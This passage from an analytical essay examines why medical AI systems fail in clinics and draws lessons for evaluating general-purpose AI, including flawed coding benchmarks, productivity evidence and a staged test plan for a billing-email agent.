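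The table lists the first serious weakness found in each case, but an early failure can hide later ones. The pneumonia models that recognised hospitals failed before anyone tested whether radiologists would use their advice well, and the better CheXpert model fell short at that later stage. In Punjab, fixing the lighting for eye photographs did not solve the problem of patients not going to a specialist.

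### Which failures a better dataset would fix

Distribution shift explains much of the skin classifiers' trouble and some of the sepsis model's trouble in hospitals with sicker patients. More varied data or local adjustment is a sensible remedy for both.

The chest X-ray models differ from these cases because a shortcut had inflated their scores even on the original test, although their accuracy also fell at new hospitals. Adding more X-rays from the original hospitals in the same proportions would not have removed the shortcut.

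A wrong label is also a fault in the data, and collecting more data with the same label repeats it. Epic later replaced its billing-code label with a clinical definition of sepsis. It also changed the algorithm and let hospitals retrain the model at the same time, so nobody can say how much the new label contributed.

In other cases, the evaluators chose the wrong measure of success, such as the number of cancers the first mammography software marked or the quality of clinicians' notes in Kenya. Retraining a model on better data does not correct this mistake.

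Other failures came from what people did with correct output. Clinical officers in Kenya fully followed only a few of the red warnings, although most were sound, and the Oxford participants often left out conditions that a chatbot had correctly suggested. A more accurate model alone would not have solved either problem.

Eye screening had a mixture of problems. Photographs from dim or hurried clinics differed from those in the test, but the system often detected poor images and gave no result for them. Better training might enable the system to read some of these, since specialists at Stanford could read most of the photographs that IDx-DR had rejected. Other photographs show too little for anyone to read, and for those the clinic needs a darker room, eye drops or a more practised photographer.

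A better dataset would therefore address the main failure in three cases (sepsis, skin and chest X-rays) and part of it in eye screening. Better data probably helped in mammography, but the new software arrived along with a new division of work, so the data's contribution is hard to isolate. For chatbots and clinic assistants, developers would need records of both what people typed and what they did next. Raman and colleagues estimate that conversations alone would have exposed only about half of the gap in the Oxford trial.

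### How typical the cases are

These seven cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often medical AI fails. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) pooled 171 studies of systems that regulators had approved or clinics were using. When the patients came from the country or city where developers had built the system, AI was right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3%. Elsewhere, AI was right in 74.1% and clinicians in 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

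Distribution shift would produce this pattern. The clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not much harder for people. But the two groups of studies involved different systems and diseases, so the fall of 8.8 points does not measure how much accuracy a single system loses when it moves to a new setting. Some studies must also belong to neither group, because clinicians averaged 77.8% across all the studies, which is higher than their average in either group.

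The sample has gaps as well. The search ended in January 2024, and the researchers had to drop 339 of 510 eligible studies for lack of data on patients or performance. Accuracy is also only one of the steps towards better health.

There is little public evidence on the later steps for regulated devices. Of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 to registered prospective trials, and three to trials that mainly measured patients' health. The team itself classified four of the 34 trials as retrospective. Companies led 32 of the trials, and 28 of the 34 mainly measured accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology had 1,059 devices and only three trials.

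An earlier count had similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023 and found randomised trials for six. The public information for almost half of the devices did not give the study design.

These counts are better evidence of what companies disclose in the United States than of what researchers know. None of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues list is known to have run solely in one country outside the US. They therefore seem to have missed MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, although the FDA has cleared a later version of the software it tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 536 papers in 2025 that reported prospective trials of AI for medical imaging, up from 417 the year before.

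Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare AI with other medical devices. Most AI products reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many devices without AI take the same route, so some of the shortage of evidence may come from how the FDA regulates devices in general.

Most studies of language models in medicine use artificial tasks. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The models outperformed humans in a third of 1,046 direct comparisons. The results depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the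 humans had. Many of the models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises the *State of Clinical AI* report, which ARISE, a Stanford–Harvard research network, published in January 2026. The report cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data, even lower than the 23% above. The gap probably reflects different search periods and definitions.

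Less famous products than those in the seven cases can run into the same trouble. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to an FDA-cleared program for finding bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half trusted the program when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. If they act on that distrust, the program can seldom correct their mistakes. The survey measured opinions rather than accuracy, and radiologists with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

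### Failures make news and successes get published

Failures of well-known products attract researchers and journalists. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, so outsiders had a good reason to test it, whereas few people would investigate an obscure tool that worked. People can also keep citing a well-known failure after the product has improved. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues used the 2021 results for Epic's original model to illustrate the risks of medical AI, although hundreds of hospitals were by then using the more accurate version. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, uses the same example.

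Selection in the journals favours successes instead, because developers have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* found that over 80% of completed AI studies sampled from trial registries still had no disclosed results after three years. Published trials are mostly favourable. Of the 54 that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, nine were neutral, four were mixed and only one was negative. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes an earlier review of 39 trials, 77% of which favoured AI.

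Selective publication could produce such figures even if most systems failed. Suppose researchers complete 100 trials, and AI helps in 40 of them. They publish 16 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60. Readers then see 20 trials, 80% of them positive, when the true rate is 40%. But researchers also leave results unpublished because they run out of money or time. If the decision to publish had nothing to do with the result, the share of positive results among published trials would be about right.

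A positive trial may also show less than it seems to. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reviewed 31 randomised trials and found that over two-thirds showed a statistically significant effect on their main measure. Most of those measures concerned the process of care, and only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias.

People who repeat a successful result can leave out its caveats. Stanford HAI reports that COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis system, reduced sepsis deaths by 17%, but does not mention how heavily that estimate depends on a projection.

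Companies do sometimes publish their own failures. The most detailed account of what went wrong in the Thai eye clinics came from Google's researchers.

### The fair comparison is with existing care

Clinicians also do worse on hard cases. Three dermatologists missed most of the cancers on dark skin in the Stanford photographs, and doctors in the Nigerian study missed nearly all the anaemia that blood tests found. In a test on difficult published cases, described by Stanford HAI, doctors were right about 20% of the time and a Microsoft system 85.5% of the time. The doctors had to work without their usual tools, so the result probably exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary care.

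PHTI's *Clinical AI*, a workshop report, recommends comparing AI with current standards of care and asking for stronger evidence where the clinical risk is higher. The right comparison depends on the setting. In Thailand, it was a grader who missed about a quarter of the cases that needed referral and could take weeks to return a result. For someone at home with a headache, it is often a search engine. However, 12 of the 54 trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review compared AI with a waiting list or no treatment, so they can't show whether AI is better than the care a patient would otherwise receive.

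Chen, Li and Lin reasonably argue that a system that only matches clinicians could still be valuable where clinicians are scarce, but their data do not establish that AI matches clinicians in such places. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about 5% of the patient groups came from these countries, and none came from low-income ones. The researchers also warn that matching overworked, poorly equipped clinicians may not be good enough.

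### What the successes share

According to Handler, the *State of Clinical AI* report found that AI helps most consistently when it supports clinicians instead of replacing them. Handler's examples include the German mammography study, whose results depended heavily on statistical adjustment, and the first randomised Kenyan study, which found fewer errors in clinicians' notes.

The seven cases fit this rule poorly. The first mammography software was used only to support radiologists, and it failed. CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists who saw its predictions, but the predictions did not improve their average accuracy. MASAI, one of the clearest successes, used software to replace the second radiologist for most examinations.

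In *State of Clinical AI Report (2026)*, Goh, Rodman and colleagues expect hospitals to favour narrow systems built for specific tasks. They may be right about what hospitals will adopt, but a narrow task does not guarantee success, since Epic's sepsis model and the first mammography software both had narrow tasks and still stumbled in clinics.

Many of the successes share a different feature, which is that the output leads to a set action without anyone having to change their mind first. A positive eye photograph leads to a referral, and in MASAI a lower risk score meant one reading instead of two. Ambient scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation, also fit, because the doctor has to produce a note anyway. Stanford HAI reports that scribes were the most widely adopted kind of clinical AI in 2025. In one study, 48 physicians reported a median saving of 20 minutes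 per half-day of clinic, though this measures a benefit to doctors, not patients' health.

Several of the disappointing results also fit this pattern, because the chest X-ray radiologists, the Kenyan clinical officers and the Oxford participants all had to weigh the system's advice against their own views. When NHS doctors overruled DERM's decisions to clear skin lesions, they used up some of the time it saved.

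But a set action is not enough by itself, and it can do harm when the result that triggers it is wrong. The Dutch skin app told people with high-risk results to see a doctor, but the only effect detected in its randomised trial was more visits for benign lesions.

A set action is not always necessary either. A set action explains how MASAI saved work, but it does not explain all of the extra cancers detected, because radiologists saw the software's scores and still decided for themselves whom to recall. In an online experiment with photographs of skin disease, doctors made more correct diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestion, even though they were free to ignore it.

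Seven cases can suggest this pattern but can't establish it, especially when the pattern comes from those same cases. Wider reviews offer some support for the idea that the arrangements around a system matter. Ceccarelli and colleagues found that the 15 trials of prediction and decision-support tools had inconsistent results, which depended on how well the tool fitted into clinical work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies because such tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons.

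Good arrangements for using a model may make up for some of its weaknesses. Epic's original sepsis model was among the least accurate systems in the seven cases, yet patients did better in the small randomised project that sent the model's alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors.

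## What the medical record implies for testing general-purpose AI

Companies also use benchmarks to compare general-purpose models, which can discuss symptoms but also write software or answer emails. Whether the medical failures cast doubt on these models' scores depends on what went wrong with the medical benchmarks, and researchers who study medical LLMs disagree about that.

### What a benchmark score can justify

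Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify putting one into use. To justify use, they want more prospective studies, which test a system on new patients. In one version of their abstract they write that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, and in another that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The first claim describes today's benchmarks and could become untrue as they improve, but the second would hold for any fixed set of cases, because stored cases cannot show what a nurse will do with a new alert.

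Even choosing promising models requires a benchmark that ranks them correctly. Alaa and colleagues, who matched licensing-exam questions with hospital patients, tested seven models on both. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the real cases, while PMY MedLLama came first on the exam and tied for fourth on the real cases. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published accuracies, is about zero, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the real notes, raises it only to about 0.1. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but a hospital using these exam scores to shortlist models would have done about as well choosing at random.

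Alaa and colleagues conclude that researchers should repair benchmarks instead of giving up on them. Each benchmark would come with a claim about what it measures, such as the ability to diagnose, and hospitals would test that claim on their own records. A hospital would publish only how well its results agreed with the benchmark results, so it would not have to share patient data. The team also compared the exam with real notes and found that it has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and that its cases contain far fewer irrelevant details than the notes do.

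### A benchmark built from clinical text

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a partial test of that approach, a benchmark of 87 tasks in nine languages drawn from patient records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks include picking out the symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis and assigning a billing code. Of the 95 LLMs tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score without worked examples in the prompt, at 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on licensing-exam questions, scored 44.2.

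The 44.8 is an average of different kinds of measure, so it doesn't show what share of the tasks a model could handle. The best result was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 34.7 for writing summaries and 9.9 for assigning medical codes. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributed the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model, and misread the lower score as meaning that it could handle fewer than half of the tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test doctors on the same tasks, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The gap between 92 and 44.8 is therefore a poor measure of how far these models were from being useful.

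Comparisons within BRIDGE are more informative. The top three models were within 0.6 points of each other, but adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 8.4 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 11.7, to a new high of 55.5. For a hospital choosing among the leading models of the time, the prompt mattered more than the model. Every model also did better on one task in English than in its Russian translation.

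BRIDGE shows that researchers can build a large benchmark from real clinical text, as Alaa and colleagues hoped. It does not yet show that such a benchmark predicts results in a clinic, because Wu and colleagues did not compare its rankings with how well the models worked in use. They recommend using it to narrow the choice of models before more expensive evaluations, the same role Zhang and colleagues allow.

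### Writing down a benchmark's assumptions

Raman and colleagues, who divided the Oxford chatbot gap into steps, blame unstated assumptions more than bad design. They propose that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers would use it to record who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the model answers one message or holds a conversation, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. Anyone planning to use a model would note which of these conditions hold in their setting. For the Oxford scenarios, the designers would record that doctors wrote complete cases and that the model's answer was final. A health service would note that patients write their own messages, leave things out and decide for themselves.

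They express the gap as a sum:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Here R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use, and each Γ_a is the change caused by the failure of one assumption. The formula is a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

Evaluators would then compare the card with the intended use, collect some real conversations, and check whether the model does worse on them. Once it does well enough, they would rank the remaining assumptions, which concern what people do with the answers, and test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

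Raman and colleagues say the early checks need only a few samples. A few samples can reveal a large problem but cannot rule out a moderate one. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of benchmark cases and 80% of real conversations. With 30 conversations, a standard statistical test would miss this drop about 60% of the time.

They are also too generous to benchmark designers when they claim that bad design is not to blame. By their estimate, a benchmark with patients' own messages and full conversations would have exposed about half of the Oxford gap. If the designers meant their scores to apply to patients, leaving those out was a design fault. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested whether BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions. But the cards take little work to produce, and they would make it harder to present an exam score as evidence of readiness.

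None of these researchers thinks a hospital should rely on an exam score, but they disagree about whether to fund a better benchmark or a trial next. The answer depends on which step is in doubt. A better benchmark can reveal unusable inputs and wrong outputs, but finding out whether anyone acts on a correct answer requires a study with people.

### The same gap in software

A researcher told Science News that this problem "exists throughout machine learning" (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*). Raman and colleagues make an exception for coding, which they call "sandboxable", meaning that evaluators can test a model on a realistic copy of the job in an isolated environment. They consider such tests representative of real use, but the record of coding benchmarks is less reassuring.

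SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The leading score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

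Some of the answers had also appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of problems or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's team had considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning the software release that introduced a setting the tests required but the problem description omitted.

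Both faults have medical counterparts. A test that rejects correct code repairs is a faulty reference standard, and a memorised answer is a shortcut because it lets a model pass the benchmark without being able to repair new code.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others accept incomplete repairs, so the errors can raise or lower scores. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the 80.3% score must include passes on broken tasks.

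Hidden tests also don't measure whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change. Maintainers review proposed changes before adding them to the official code, and they can reject one that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to predict this decision. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8's change printed the right warnings but failed because it sent only the first line of a longer message through the new function the model had been asked to use. Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models tested, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

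FrontierCode measures something closer to real use than hidden tests do. But it still replaces the maintainer with a list of rules, some of which another language model applies. Lu and colleagues do not report how often maintainers merged the changes that passed.

### More code, but less growth in finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what programmers produced rather than benchmark scores. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

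| Measure of output | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

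A standard formula shows how strong that limit is. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, multiplying the AI input by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and multiplying it by a million raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but the result resembles the medical cases, in which a better model helped little if the next person in the chain did nothing differently.

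The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, though barely in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The researchers could not determine which, and they did not study software that companies write for their own use. Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, some of the increase may also reflect busy periods that the matching did not account for.

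Even so, a 30% rise in releases is a real gain, and larger than the improvement in final outcomes in most of the medical cases. A company that expected releases to rise as much as commits would have been disappointed, but it could still find the tools well worth paying for.

### Evidence against pessimism

Low scores can also rise quickly. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and its broken tasks cannot be the only reason. Even if the later models passed every broken task, they must have passed about 72% of the sound ones, whereas the earlier models could have passed at most a third of them. Memorised answers may explain some of the gain, although OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

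The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. If scores rise as they did on SWE-bench Pro, any conclusion from this result that models can pass exams but not do paid work may soon be out of date.

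Some medical results may be out of date too, especially those from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Better models should help most where the output itself was wrong or the model failed to ask an obvious question.

The index is less informative about failures that happen after the AI produces its output. A freelance project ends in a finished product that a judge can inspect. In the Kenyan clinics, a correct warning was useful only if an officer changed the treatment, and a more capable model would not necessarily lead officers to do that more often.

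### Where general-purpose AI differs from a medical device

A mammography system receives one kind of image from a population with a fairly stable rate of cancer, so its sensitivity and positive predictive value have a clear meaning. A general model has no fixed population. It may receive a child's homework one minute and a contract the next, and no single error rate applies to both. Even within medicine, the best BRIDGE scores ranged from 76.0 on neurology tasks to 22.5 on cancer tasks. Gu and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 with and without medical images, recommend reporting separate scores for different abilities and choosing benchmarks that suit the intended use, which for a general model means evaluating each job separately.

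Models also change faster than trials finish. The Swedish mammography trial took almost five years to report its main result, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Evaluators can partly solve this by studying the model's performance separately from people's behavior. Accuracy tests are easy enough to repeat for every version. Employees' responses to warnings probably change more slowly, so a study of them may remain useful for longer, though a model with clearer explanations could change those responses too.

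General-purpose agents have a large advantage in testing because evaluators can run them in a sandbox without hurting anyone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents on that benchmark work alone in an isolated environment containing the project's actual code. Evaluators can let an agent fail there hundreds of times, which no hospital could allow with patients. A sandbox is most useful for jobs a computer can check and least useful where success depends on how someone else responds.

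General models also take instructions in ordinary language, so their results can depend on how someone presents a task. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, takes the same list of facts from every patient's record, so nobody has to decide how to word a question. When researchers gave six general models the same four medical emergencies in different formats, the share of responses that underestimated the urgency ranged from 17% to 50%. Evaluators of a general agent need to present tasks as users will, and to repeat the check for each new version.

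### A test plan for one agent

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) sketches an evaluation of a hypothetical coding assistant for a company with 5,000 engineers. The seller reports a benchmark score of 89% and says engineers finish tasks 32% faster. Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead measure the assistant's effect separately on groups such as junior engineers, security staff and the people who use the software. They would also check later what the engineers can do without the assistant. Few of the medical studies did this for clinicians.

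The following plan is for a simpler, invented job. A company receives 10,000 billing emails a month and wants an agent to read each one, look up the customer's account and draft a reply, with a refund if one is due.

| Step | What the company does | Assumption it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the job | Fills in a card on who writes the emails, what the agent can see, who decides and what counts as success; picks three models from the closest benchmarks | The benchmark tasks resemble this job |
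| 2. Replay old emails | Runs the models on past emails, hiding anything staff added after each one arrived | The agent can read the company's emails and answer them correctly |
| 3. Change the wording | Repeats some emails with the same facts in different words | The wording of an email does not change the agent's decisions |
| 4. Run a silent trial | Lets the agent draft replies to live emails for a month without showing them to anyone | Current emails and live account data resemble the archive |
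| 5. Watch people use it | Asks ten employees to approve or correct drafts, including some planted errors that the system blocks from going out | Employees accept good drafts and catch bad ones |
| 6. Run a randomised trial | Assigns employees by chance to work with or without the agent | Better drafts solve more customers' problems |
| 7. Keep checking | Reviews a random sample every week and repeats steps 2 and 3 after each model update | Earlier results still apply |

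The replay needs a sample with the right mix of cases. Suppose 4% of emails deserve a refund, and the agent approves 95% of the valid claims and 3% of the rest. In a normal month of 10,000 emails, it would approve 380 valid refunds and 288 mistaken ones, so only 57% of its approvals would be correct. A random sample of 500 emails would reveal the mistaken refunds but would contain only about 20 valid claims. The company should add perhaps 200 known valid claims and use them only to measure what share of valid claims the agent approves. Two employees should judge each case separately, because a past decision to refuse a refund may have been wrong.

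*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) recommends the same kind of replay for medical systems, using archives from several hospitals, before any clinician sees an output. The silent trial is still necessary because an archive may have lost attachments or stored them in a different format, as with the Toronto kidney images.

The randomised trial should measure whether the customer's problem is solved, since polite and complete replies are only a proxy for that. Suppose 80% of customers normally need no further contact within two weeks. Detecting a rise to 82% would take about 6,000 emails in each group, or five weeks of email for both groups combined. The trial would need somewhat more because the company assigns employees, rather than single emails, to each group. Assigning single emails would be quicker, but employees might learn from the agent's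 drafts and use the same ideas when answering emails in the comparison group. The trial should also count mistaken refunds and staff time, and end with a week in which everyone works without the agent, to see whether its users have lost any skill.

After the launch, a random sample of replies gives a more reliable estimate of the error rate than complaints and corrections do. The PACS-AI team found that clinicians reviewed cases more often when the system had flagged them or disagreed with them, and employees may likewise overlook errors in drafts that seem fine. If 196 of 200 sampled replies are correct, the observed accuracy is 98%, and the company can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above about 95.6%. It should decide before the launch how low that bound may fall before employees go back to checking every reply.

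*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) recommends a similar return to full review for medical agents, and warns that a threshold set at one hospital may not suit another. If the company's office in another country wants to use the agent, that office should start again at step 2 with its own customers' emails.
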